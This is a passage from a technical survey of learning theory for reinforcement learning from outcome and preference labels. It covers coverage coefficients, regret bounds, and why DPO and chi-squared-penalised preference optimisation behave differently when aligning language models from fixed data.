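The coefficient can be infinite for an easy problem because it measures how hard it is to recover the step rewards themselves, which a learner may not need. It is the right measure for that task. Ren and Xie prove that the squared error in the fitted step rewards is at most of order κ_μ(σ) × V_max² × log(class size)/n, where V_max is the highest possible score. They also show that when the labels are noisy enough, the number of samples needed to tell two candidates apart can be proportional to the same ratio for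 that pair.

The Bellman inverse coefficient, χ_μ(σ), concerns planning. Like OPAC for sums, the generalised algorithm evaluates a policy backwards, one step at a time. It therefore needs a rule σ_h(u, v) that combines the reward u at step h with the score v from the remaining steps. The rule is u + v for a sum and u × v for all-success. The planning target for a step applies this rule to a candidate's reward and the critic's average estimate for the next step.

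χ_μ(σ) = max over π, f and r ≠ r′ of (sum over h of the mean of (r_h − r′_h)²) / (sum over h of the mean of (target under r − target under r′)²)

Both candidates use the same policy π and critic f. When a trajectory's score is the sum of its steps, subtracting one candidate's target from the other's cancels the estimate of the future and leaves only r_h − r′_h, so χ_μ(σ) is exactly 1.

With all-success, the difference in rewards is multiplied by the estimated chance that every remaining step succeeds. The algorithm starts from a random policy, which has a 1 in 2^29 chance of getting the last 29 of 30 steps right. This alone makes χ_μ(σ) at least 2^58, or about 2.9 × 10^17. If a policy is certain to fail later, the target is 0 whether or not the current action is correct, and the coefficient is infinite.

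Another of their examples is a "game-over" rule, which adds up rewards up to and including the first that is zero or negative and ignores the rest. Ten rewards of 0.1 give a score of 1, and so do rewards of 1, 1 and −1 followed by any others. The steady run and the run that failed at its third step have the same outcome label, although step rewards would distinguish them immediately.

### What Theorem 6 guarantees

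If the classes of rewards and critics are rich enough and the algorithm runs for enough rounds, Theorem 6 bounds the loss of generalised OPAC by something of order

V_max² × L × [√(κ_μ(σ) × H² × C_step / n) + √(χ_μ(σ) × H⁴ / n)]

where L limits how fast σ_h can change with the step reward. If V_max, L and the two coefficients grow only polynomially with H, the number of trajectories needed does too, for a given C_step.

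The bound is loose. For a plain sum with returns up to H and C_step constant, the bound with both coefficients set to 1 requires on the order of H⁸/ε² samples. Rescaling returns to between 0 and 1 before applying the theorem lowers this to H⁶/ε², but the separate analysis for sums needs only H⁴/ε².

The theorem also requires the learner to know the rule σ, which is reasonable for a proof checker but not for essays, because nobody can write down how a reader combines the paragraphs. In addition, σ_h(u, v) must have the form a(u) × v + b(u), so that the algorithm can replace an uncertain future with its average. A score equal to the highest single reward in the run doesn't have this form. Suppose the current reward is 0.5 and the best later reward will be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected score is 0.75, but replacing the best later reward with its average of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5.

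The factor a(u) must lie between 0 and 1, and both a and b must be continuous. The game-over rule breaks continuity, because a tiny change in a reward near zero determines whether the rest of the run counts. Finally, for every estimate the critic might make, there must be a step reward that would produce it. All-success can violate this condition, because if the estimated chance of later success is 0, no current reward produces a positive estimate. Ren and Xie acknowledge that their conditions don't fully characterise which trajectory-level objectives are learnable.

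### When the data already contain successes

The exponential bound depends on successes being extremely rare. If a share p of the logged runs succeed, in a deterministic task with a fixed starting state and exact labels, the learner can succeed by repeating any successful run. A sample of about 2.1/p runs has a 7/8 chance of including a successful one. If p is 5%, that is 41 runs.

A long horizon doesn't by itself make p small. If only five of the 30 steps matter and either action works at the others, a coin-tossing policy succeeds once in 32 runs, and 66 records give the same 7/8 chance. If all 30 steps matter but the logging policy picks the right action 90% of the time at each, about 4.2% of its runs succeed and 48 records are enough.

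Trajectory coverage reflects this too. For a policy that always succeeds, C_traj is at least 1/p, and it equals 1/p if the policy produces the successful runs in the same proportions as the data. Ren and Xie therefore offer an alternative to the first term of Theorem 6 that replaces C_step with C_traj and uses a version of κ measured on the target's own runs. As they define it, this version is infinite in the task from Theorem 5, because two wrong candidates can differ on the steps of the correct run while both give it a score of 0. But their proof only compares each candidate with the true reward function, and for those pairs the ratio is at most H.

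The second term still contains χ_μ(σ), which stays enormous even if successes are common, because the algorithm also has to evaluate policies that rarely succeed. Theorem 6 therefore gives no useful guarantee for some tasks that a learner could solve by repeating one recorded run.

Repeating a successful run doesn't work if its success depended on chance, or if the next task starts from a different problem. Varied problems also make the overall success rate misleading. Suppose every logged attempt at half the problems succeeds, and every attempt at the other half fails. The success rate is 50%, but every label for the unsolved half is 0, as in Theorem 5. Unless something the learner learned from the solved problems carries over, it has little information about how to solve the rest. For a target policy that solves every problem, C_traj is infinite, because none of its solutions to the unsolved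 half appear in the data.

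## Does collecting new trajectories remove the difficulty?

Collecting new trajectories sometimes removes the difficulty. In online learning, the learner picks a policy, runs it, receives a label for that run, and uses all its data so far to pick the next policy. In the two-step task whose records contain only ab and ba, an online learner can try aa and identify the world from a single outcome label.

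The all-success score remains hard to learn even when the learner can collect new trajectories. With 30 steps and two actions at each, an online learner can avoid repeating failed sequences, but it still has to try about 940 million sequences to bring its expected loss below 1/8. With a fixed dataset of actions chosen by coin toss, the same goal takes about 2.2 billion runs. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a similar bound for algorithms that generate responses from a reference model and check whether each is correct. For any C up to 2^H, there is a problem with a sequence-level coverage coefficient (the counterpart of C_traj) of at most C on which an algorithm that checks at most C/40 responses has at most a 1 in 4 chance of seeing a correct one. With C = 2^30, C/40 is about 27 million checks.

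With additive reward, online results are much more favourable, with an important exception. Most of them bound the regret, which is how far the value of the learner's policy falls below the best policy's value, summed over all K runs. If the learner then picks one of its K policies at random, its expected loss is the regret divided by K. So if the regret is c√K, c²/ε² runs are enough for an expected loss of ε.

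### Estimating step rewards from totals

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gave the first regret bounds for a learner that sees the states and actions of each run but only the sum of its rewards. Each run gives one linear equation, in which the observed total equals each state-action pair's visit count times its unknown reward, summed over all pairs, plus noise. Least squares estimates the rewards from these equations. The noise is fairly mild because the total is a sum of H independent rewards, and its standard deviation is at most √H/2.

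The learner also has to choose informative policies. If it only alternated between ab and ba, it would recreate the useless dataset from Theorem 2. Efroni and colleagues therefore add a bonus to each policy's estimated return. The bonus is large when past runs leave that return uncertain. For a policy with expected visit counts d, it is proportional to √(dᵀA⁻¹d). The matrix A starts as H times the identity, and each run adds the outer product of its visit counts. After 100 runs of ab, the square root is about 0.1 for ab and 1.0 for aa. The estimated returns of ab and aa are both close to 1, so the bonus makes the learner run aa or bb next, and either one identifies the world.

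With S states, A actions and known transition probabilities, this method has regret of order SAH√K. Finding the policy with the highest estimate plus bonus is computationally hard, so the paper also analyses Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling adds random noise to the estimated rewards and plays the policy that is best under those noisy rewards. Its regret is of order (SA)^1.5 × H√K with known transitions, and S² × A^1.5 × H^1.5 × √K if the learner must estimate them.

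These bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use in very large tasks. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) removes that dependence for tasks whose rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. Ordinary step-by-step planning cannot handle the bonus, because it depends on the whole trajectory. The paper's algorithm, RE-LSVI, instead draws random noise whose spread matches the uncertainty about totals, adds it to the estimated rewards, and plans as usual. A single draw overestimates the best policy's value only with some constant probability, so RE-LSVI makes several draws and follows the plan with the highest estimated value. If each draw had a 16% chance of being high enough, 27 draws would all fail less than 1% of the time.

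RE-LSVI has regret of order √(d⁵H⁷K). "Near-optimal" in the paper's title refers to the growth with K. The corresponding number of runs is d⁵H⁷/ε². At H = 20, the factor H⁷ alone is 1.28 billion.

*Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) proves that learning from totals can be worse than learning from step rewards, which none of the upper bounds above shows. In its setting, an adversary chooses the loss of every state-action pair and can change it from run to run. With known transitions, every algorithm that receives only totals has regret of at least order H²√(SAK) on some problem, while the best algorithms that receive each step's loss achieve order H√(SAK). Because of the extra factor of H, matching the same average regret takes on the order of H² times as many runs.

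Ren and Xie's offline chain had the same H² gap when labels were 0 or H, and a similar mechanism can produce the gap here. An adversary can shift all H losses in a run up or down by the same random amount. The total loss then varies by an amount proportional to H, which hides a small difference at any one step.

When SA is at least H², the algorithm of Lancewicki and Mansour matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For each action at a given state and step, it estimates the average total loss of runs that take that action there. Under a Markov policy, once the state is known, the choice of action does not depend on what happened earlier. Earlier losses therefore add the same amount to every action's average and do not affect the differences between actions.

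The two-step task shows why the Markov condition matters. In world 1, where a earns 1 and b earns 0, a policy that picks each action by coin toss has an average return of 1.5 when the first action is a and 0.5 when it is b. The difference of 1 equals the difference in the actions' rewards. In the records of Theorem 2, both averages are 1, so they don't reveal this difference. An online learner can choose a Markov policy to collect its data, while an offline learner depends on its records having come from one.

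Learning from totals doesn't change how regret grows with the number of runs. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms for known transitions whose regret grows logarithmically with the number of runs when losses follow a fixed distribution, and as the square root of that number when an adversary chooses them. It also proves matching lower bounds for both cases.

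### Learning from one bit per run

A label that only records success or failure is coarser than a total. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that a run with features φ(τ) succeeds with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ(τ)))

where the learner knows the d features but not the weights w. Scores w·φ(τ) lie between −B and B, and the goal is to maximise the probability of success.

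Even if the score is a sum over steps, the best policy may have to depend on what happened earlier in the run. Suppose the last step offers a safe action that adds nothing to the score and a risky one that adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. If the score so far is −3, the risky action is better, because it succeeds 14% of the time and the safe one 5%. If the score so far is 3, the safe action is better, with a 95% chance of success compared with 86% for the risky one.

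Chatterji and colleagues fit w by logistic regression and add bonuses for uncertainty about the weights and the transitions. They then play the policy with the highest optimistic success rate. Their regret bound is of order

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd) × (d³ + B^1.5)] × √K

plus a term that does not grow with K. Here κ is the slope constant from the offline bounds, and it grows like exp(B). Since the regret contains √κ, the number of runs grows in proportion to κ. Finding the optimistic policy may be computationally hard. A second version is efficient, but it assumes that features add up over steps and that some policy explores every feature direction, and its regret grows somewhat faster with K.

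Later lower bounds indicate that an exponential factor can be unavoidable with binary labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each run of H steps into m equal segments and labels each segment once, so m = 1 is trajectory feedback and m = H is step feedback. For binary labels, both its upper and lower regret bounds contain a factor of exp(H × r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest possible step reward. The table uses H = 20 and r_max = 1.

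| Labels per run, m | Factor in the regret | Factor in the number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 490 million |
| 2 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 12 | 148 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

In this example, giving each run two labels instead of one therefore removes most of the penalty. If the labels are sums, the number of segments has almost no effect on the regret bounds. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same contrast in linear tasks, with lower bounds for known transitions. For binary labels, it also considers segments of unequal length, and its regret bound is smallest when the segments are equally long.

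Sums can be as good as step rewards if an action earns the same average reward at every step. If a run plays action a twenty times, its total divided by 20 is as accurate as the average of twenty separate rewards. This does not work on the chain with a different hidden action at every step, where replacing step rewards with their sum multiplied the number of records needed by H.

The exponential lower bound for binary labels is consistent with the result for SE-POPO, which learns from preferences and keeps replacing weak opponents. Under the logistic model, a success-or-failure label is equivalent to a comparison with a fixed opponent whose score is 0. If every good run nearly always beats that opponent, the labels barely distinguish between good runs, and the learner cannot switch to a stronger opponent.

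### An upper bound based on coverability

The regret bounds above all rely on a small number of states or on known features. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, allow general classes of reward functions. In place of C_step, which requires a logging policy, they use coverability:

C_cov = min over μ_1, …, μ_H of max over h, π, s, a of P_π(s_h = s, a_h = a) / μ_h(s, a)

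Each μ_h is a distribution over state-action pairs, and π ranges over the policies the learner might play. C_cov is therefore the best all-policy step coverage that any dataset could have. It depends on the transitions but not on the rewards.

With one state and two actions, C_cov is at most 2 for any horizon, because each μ_h can split its probability evenly between the actions. In the earlier task where playing b leads to a permanent dead end, C_cov is at most 4, because each step has only four state-action pairs. Records collected by coin tossing had a C_step of 1,048,576 in that task, but an online learner can avoid the dead end by continuing to play a.

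The algorithm of Chen and colleagues is an optimistic counterpart of OPAC. In each round it chooses a candidate reward function r and a function f that estimates the return still to come, so as to maximise

λ × (return that f predicts from the start) − (Bellman error) − (label error)

where λ sets the weight on optimism. It then carries out H runs. In run h, it follows the policy that f recommends for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy after that. The policies in consecutive runs differ at only one step, which lets the proof separate that step's contribution to the total.

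When returns lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs on the order of C_cov × d × H³/ε² runs, where d measures the complexity of the function classes. When returns lie between 0 and H, H³ becomes H⁵. The algorithm needs only about H times as many runs as GOLF, an existing algorithm for step rewards. The guarantee assumes that reward is additive and, much like OPAC's guarantee, that the function classes contain the true functions and can represent one step of the Bellman calculation.

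Choosing r and f together matters. A simpler learner might fit r to the observed totals and then plan with it. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example with two candidates, where the first action makes no difference.

| Candidate | First-step reward | Second-step reward, a | Second-step reward, b | Total ending in a | Total ending in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
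| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both candidates fit any run that ends in b. If the learner selects the false one, it keeps playing b, observes the predicted 0.39, and loses 0.01 on every run. Joint optimisation avoids this because, once the data have ruled out more optimistic predictions, the true candidate has the highest predicted return, 0.40, so the learner tries a.

If transitions are deterministic, a simpler algorithm can use only the value function. The reward at each step is the difference between the return expected before and after it, so the learner can fit the sum of these differences to each trajectory's total reward. The algorithm needs neither a separate reward class nor the assumption about the Bellman calculation, but its bound contains H⁴ instead of H³.

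For preferences, the learner compares each exploratory run with a run of the reference policy, and the bound keeps the form C_cov × d × H³/ε². This form omits a constant, which is 4 × exp(2β)/β² in the proof, where β is the multiplier in the Bradley-Terry model. The constant is about 30 at β = 1 and 2.4 × 10^15 at β = 20, which corresponds to returns between 0 and 20 with a multiplier of 1. The reference policy is the kind of fixed opponent that SE-POPO replaced.

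### Additive rewards whose useful signal cancels

Chen and colleagues also show that learning online from outcome labels can take exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards, even when the reward is additive, the transitions are known and there are only two steps. Their task has a set of N unit vectors in d dimensions, no two of which point in nearly the same direction. One of them, v, is secret. The learner first picks a vector from the set, and that vector becomes the next state. The second action has no effect.

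The first reward increases with the inner product of the chosen vector and v, and includes a small bonus if the chosen vector is v itself. The second reward decreases with that inner product at the same rate.

| Match with the secret vector | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the secret vector) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
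| −0.5 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

With step rewards, the second reward is linear in v, so each run gives a noisy linear equation for the coordinates of v, whatever the learner chooses. On the order of d²/ε² runs are enough. With outcome labels, the match cancels in the sum, so every wrong choice has the same average total. The learner has to test the vectors one at a time until it finds one that succeeds 78% of the time instead of 67%.

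The set can contain about 1.5^(d/2) vectors, which is 25,000 at d = 50 and 640 million at d = 100. The number of runs needed for a loss below 0.1 therefore grows exponentially with d. The horizon is always 2, so this growth differs from the 2^H growth in the all-success task.

The upper bound doesn't help here because coverability is exponentially large. For each of the N vectors, some policy picks it as the first action with certainty. Any distribution μ_1 gives at least one of these vectors a probability of 1/N or less, so C_cov is at least N. Algorithms for step rewards avoid this factor by exploiting the simple shape of each reward function. The sum of the rewards lacks that shape because the increasing and decreasing parts cancel, leaving only a spike at v.

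Neither a large number of actions nor nonlinear rewards would be enough alone to create the difficulty. If both rewards were exactly linear in known features, their sum would be linear too, and a method like that of Efroni and colleagues could learn it from a number of runs polynomial in d, even with many actions. With few states and actions, C_cov is small and the upper bound applies even if the rewards are nonlinear.

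### Needing fewer labels than runs

Online learning also makes it possible to generate many trajectories and ask people about only a few. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) does this with an interface between a person and an existing reward-based algorithm. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory, the interface uses each function in the set to calculate how much better that trajectory is than a fixed reference trajectory. If the results are nearly the same, it returns that value without asking anyone. Otherwise, it asks for repeated comparisons with the reference, converts the win rate into a reward difference, and removes functions that no longer fit.

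The number of runs is the same as for the underlying algorithm. The number of comparisons is of order

D² / (α² × g²)

and does not depend on the number of runs. D is the eluder dimension of the reward class, which limits how often a new trajectory can surprise a learner whose reward functions fit the earlier ones. For linear rewards, it is roughly the number of features. The error that the underlying algorithm can tolerate in its rewards is g, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into preference probabilities.

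The reduction requires that this curve is known, that its slope is never too close to zero, and that the reward class contains the true function. Wang and colleagues prove that without these conditions, the optimal policy can be impossible to identify. Suppose people always prefer the better outcome, however small the difference, and three outcomes score 0, x and 1. Comparisons reveal their order but not x. The learner then can't tell whether an action that always gives the middle outcome is better than one that gives the best or worst with equal probability, because that depends on whether x is above 1/2.

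The paper concludes that preference-based learning needs little or no more data than reward-based learning for many preference models. This result compares preferences with numerical rewards, not trajectory-level feedback with step-level feedback. If people compare whole trajectories, the interface produces one number per trajectory, so the underlying algorithm must be able to learn from outcome labels. The interface can use an algorithm designed for step rewards only if people compare single state-action pairs.

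The earlier obstacles also apply to the reduction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 1/α² is the κ² in FREEHAND's guarantee, so it grows exponentially with the range of returns. In the task with the secret vector, almost every untested vector could still be a surprise, so D is about N.

Some preferences don't come from scores. For example, a person might prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. For such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They show how to find it by solving a two-player game with methods from reward-based learning.

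*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) separates the two counts more completely. Its algorithm, REGIME, collects all its trajectories before requesting any labels. It first explores to estimate the transition probabilities, then selects pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs left uncertain, and runs them. People judge all the resulting pairs of trajectories in one batch, and the algorithm fits a reward function to their judgments and plans with it.

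In the two-step task with a separate feature for each action at each step, the first two pairs would be aa with bb and ab with ba, in either order. REGIME would therefore collect the trajectories missing from Theorem 2 without knowing anything about the rewards. Ignoring factors that depend on H and the size of the features, it needs about

(S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² trajectory pairs and κ²d²/ε² human labels

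when there are S states and A actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features and a score range of 1, the first expression is about 200 million/ε² and the second about 10,000/ε². Most of the runs serve only to learn the transitions, which requires no human judgement.

This guarantee assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that a procedure exists for learning the transitions without rewards. The saving also depends on the range of returns. With returns up to 20, κ²d² is about 10^20 and is by far the largest term in both counts, so almost every run would need a label.

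An online learner can also start from a fixed preference dataset. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues study datasets that may be biased or come from an unreliable rater. Their algorithm, PSPL, uses the data to form probability distributions over possible rewards and transitions, then collects new comparisons to find the best policy. They prove a bound on the final policy's average loss across possible rewards and transitions, weighted by those distributions.

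## What do the bounds imply for aligning language models from fixed preference data?

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To describe this as a Markov decision process, theorists usually treat the next token as the action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the transitions are deterministic and the learner knows them. Under this description, step coverage loses its advantage over trajectory coverage.

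### Why the two kinds of coverage become equal

The last state contains the whole response except its final token, and the last action is that token. The probability of this state-action pair is therefore the probability of the entire trajectory, so the largest ratio at the last step is C_traj. Since C_step is the largest ratio over all steps and never exceeds C_traj, the two coefficients are equal. Jia and colleagues make the same point about token-level models.

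Small differences between the two policies' token probabilities compound over a response. Suppose the target policy always writes one particular response, and the logging policy gives each token in that response a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99%, given the tokens before it. The ratio is then 1.01 for a single token, and each further token multiplies it by 1.01.

| Length of the response | C_step and C_traj, ratio of 1.01 per token | C_step and C_traj, ratio of 1.05 per token |
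|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2.7 | 130 |
| 500 tokens | 145 | 39 billion |
| 1,000 tokens | 21,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

For a 1,000-token response and a per-token ratio of 1.01, only about one logged response in 21,000 matches the target policy's, even though the two policies almost agree on every token.

The other conditions for learning with step coverage now hold automatically. Any logging policy is Markov because the state contains the full history, even if the records combine responses from several models. Any score is additive because the reward for the last token can equal the whole score. The guarantee of Jia and colleagues therefore applies however the text is scored. However, C_step is now as large as C_traj, and the factor of H³ is a billion for a response of 1,000 tokens. An analysis that treats the whole response as a single action avoids that factor.

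If the state is the full text, the records in Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues are useless simply because data are missing, and C_step is infinite. Under the same definition of the state, C_step becomes 2^H in the all-success task of Ren and Xie.

Step rewards have the same problem in the worst case. If the whole score arrives with the last token, labelling every token gives only zeros and then the outcome label. Step rewards help when what a learner finds out from them in one context also applies in others. In the all-success task, one labelled run was enough because the correct action at each step didn't depend on the earlier actions. A learner that treated each prefix as unrelated to the others could not have used that fact.

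Choosing a response is thus close to a one-step choice among an enormous number of actions, and many analyses of alignment treat it that way. Zhan and colleagues' lower bound of order C_traj/ε² applies directly, since it holds even at H = 1. With C_traj = 21,000 and ε = 0.05, C_traj/ε² is 8.4 million. For the two worlds in the proof, the normal approximation used earlier gives a figure closer to 480,000 comparisons for a single prompt.

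### What DPO's guarantee requires

Many developers train on preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from a reference model, usually one that developers have already trained on example responses. The goal is to maximise

expected score − β × KL(policy, reference)

Here KL is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over responses from the policy, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a response. The weight β sets how costly it is to move away from the reference model. The best policy for this objective is

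π(response) = π_ref(response) × exp(score/β) / constant

so a response's score equals β × ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when a person compares two responses to the same prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the score in the Bradley-Terry model, then looks for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable. It needs no separate reward model.

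A small β turns mild preferences into large changes in probability. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and people prefer one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. A policy that fits this preference rate exactly makes the preferred response 2.7 times as likely as the other if β = 1, and 22,000 times as likely if β = 0.1.

For a whole response, ln(π/π_ref) is the sum of the same quantity over its tokens. A policy therefore acts as an additive reward function, which lets Jia and colleagues apply their change-of-measure lemma to DPO. Their Theorem 5 bounds the shortfall on the penalised objective by the same expression as their earlier theorem for comparisons. The number of comparisons needed again grows like H³ × C, where C is now the largest C_step of any policy in the class. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences,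 deterministic transitions and a class of Markov policies that contains the best policy for the penalised objective. It also assumes that ln(π/π_ref) lies between −V_max/β and V_max/β for every policy and trajectory, where V_max is the highest possible score. This last condition alone limits C_traj to exp(V_max/β), but that limit is 485 million when V_max = 1 and β = 0.05.

For text, C in this bound is again a trajectory coefficient, so Theorem 5 gives no saving. Jia and colleagues expect the theorem to help where different histories lead to the same state, as in robotics. Suppose a robot chooses the left or right lane at each of H stages, the state is its current lane, and the logging policy picks each lane with probability 1/2. C_step is then at most 4 for every policy. If each choice of the left lane gives a reward of 1/H and β is also 1/H, the best policy for the penalised objective goes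 left 73% of the time, and its C_traj is about 1.46^H.

| Stages | C_traj | H³ × C_step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^16 | 4 million |

Ignoring constants, the step-coverage bound is the better one from about 31 stages onwards.

### What coarser states would have to satisfy

One could treat a reasoning step or a dialogue turn, rather than a token, as the action. Dividing a 1,000-token solution into 20 reasoning steps reduces H³ from a billion to 8,000. But coverage does not improve if the state is still the full text, because the last state contains all the text before the last step.

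To improve coverage, the state has to be a summary that many different texts share. For a mathematical solution, it might list the facts established so far, so that two solutions reaching the same facts by different routes would share a state. The conditions on such a summary follow from the proof of the lemma. Given the summary, the logging policy's next step must not depend on how the text reached that summary. The next summary must depend only on the current one and the step taken. The score must be a sum of rewards that each depend on one summary and one step, and the records must cover the target's steps.

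These conditions are hard for a language model to meet, because its output depends on the exact wording of everything so far. Suppose a model tends to include an example in either the first or the second paragraph, but not in both, and the summary doesn't mention examples. The records then resemble those in Theorem 2. If both kinds of response are equally good, comparing them can't show whether examples help or harm. Adding "has already given an example" to the summary makes the logging policy Markov again, but the data then poorly cover a target policy that gives an example in both paragraphs.

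A developer could test a proposed summary by having the model continue pairs of texts that share the same summary. If the two sets of continuations differ in content or in the scores people give them, the summary leaves out something that matters. In dialogue, a person judging a whole conversation may object to a contradiction between two distant turns, so the state would need to record enough of what the model has said to detect it.

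### What a KL penalty guarantees

If scores lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy for the penalised objective gives no response more than exp(R_max/β) times its reference probability. Data from the reference model therefore always cover this policy to some extent. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses this to show that a learner can optimise its best-fitting estimate, without pessimism, and needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. This number is also multiplied by a factor that *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives as exp(1/β) for scores between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

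The limit on the ratio also relies on deterministic transitions. User replies in a dialogue and results from outside tools are partly random. At each step, the best policy shifts probability towards actions with higher expected value. When transitions are deterministic, these shifts combine into a single factor that depends on the run's total score. When transitions are random, a run can contain many promising choices, each followed by bad luck, so the product of the shifts can be large even though the total score is low. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, notes that an earlier analysis multiplies the ratios of individual steps and obtains exp(H(H+1)/β) in place of exp(H/β). For H = 10 and β = 10, these are about 60,000 and 2.7. Liu proves that coverage is better than the larger figure suggests, but events that are rare under the best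 policy can still be much rarer in the data.

More seriously, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to a response that the reference model writes once in a million times. The ratio for that response is 100,000, but the KL divergence is only 1.06, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.053. If the learner overestimates the response's score by 0.6 relative to the others, the move looks worthwhile. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons would have an 82% chance of not containing the response.

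*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) requires only that the data cover policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. This is weaker than requiring coverage of every policy, but the example shows that a policy within that divergence can still put substantial probability on a response that almost never appears in the data.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a worked example with four responses and n comparisons. The reference model writes a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a poor response otherwise. The safe response scores 0.5 and the poor one 0. One of the rare responses scores 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which.

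With n = 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both possibilities then fit the comparisons equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the bad rare response a probability of 96%, and the policy loses 0.48 relative to always writing the safe response. The safe response's probability falls from 50% to 4%, and the poor response also becomes less likely. Huang and colleagues connect this with several groups' observation that, in practice, DPO makes both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely.

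A larger β would have prevented most of the damage. At β = 0.145, the loss in this example is only about 0.03. Huang and colleagues report a more complex construction in which no β works well for DPO.

### Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty

Their alternative, χPO, penalises the average ratio itself:

C_avg = average of π/π_ref over responses from the policy

Up to a constant shift and scaling, this is the chi-squared divergence. In the DPO formula, χPO replaces ln(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref) and clips extreme differences. In the four-response example, again with β = 0.05, χPO gives the rare bad response a probability of 0.5% instead of 96%, and the loss falls to about 0.003.

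The advantage comes from how reward errors transfer to a new policy. If the learner's typical error on logged responses is e, its average error under another policy can be about √C_avg × e. Subtracting a penalty of β × C_avg leaves at most

√C_avg × e − β × C_avg ≤ e²/(4β)

whatever the value of C_avg. With e = 0.02 and β = 0.01, the learner can gain at most 0.01 from its own errors, however far it moves from the reference model. KL cannot give such a guarantee. If a policy puts all its probability on one response, its KL divergence is only ln C_avg, which grows much more slowly than √C_avg.

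The difference also appears in the largest ratio that each penalty allows for its best policy when scores lie between 0 and 1.

| β | KL penalty, exp(1/β) | Mixed penalty in χPO, about 1 + 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 |

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO needs on the order of

V_max² × exp(4·R_max) × C_avg × log(class size) / ε²

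comparisons to come within ε of a target. Only the target's own C_avg enters, so the data need not cover every policy. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the best policy for the χPO penalty, and V_max limits the score differences that the policies imply.

C_avg never exceeds C_traj and can be far smaller. Suppose a response is 1,000 choices between two words, the reference model picks each word half the time, and the target picks one of them 50.5% of the time. The largest ratio of the target's probability for a response to the reference model's is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, but C_avg is only about 1.1. If the target always produces one response that the reference model produces once in 21,000 times, C_avg is also 21,000. A chi-squared penalty keeps the learner from relying on its estimates for such a response, but it doesn't make the response more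 common in the data.

Huang and colleagues also compared χPO with DPO on summarising texts. They trained a language model with one billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. The large gaps appear at β = 0.005, but the same β doesn't constrain the two methods equally, since DPO's KL penalty allows far larger probability ratios between the trained policy and the reference policy. The experiment therefore shows that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β or too much training, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

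If preferences don't come from scores, it is no longer enough for the data to cover the target policy, which is now one that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy with a coefficient of at most 2. Every algorithm still falls short of the target by a fixed amount in at least one of the two problems, however many comparisons it has. To know that no other policy beats the target more than half the time, an algorithm needs information about those other policies, and the data may not contain it.

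### Lower bounds for penalised learning

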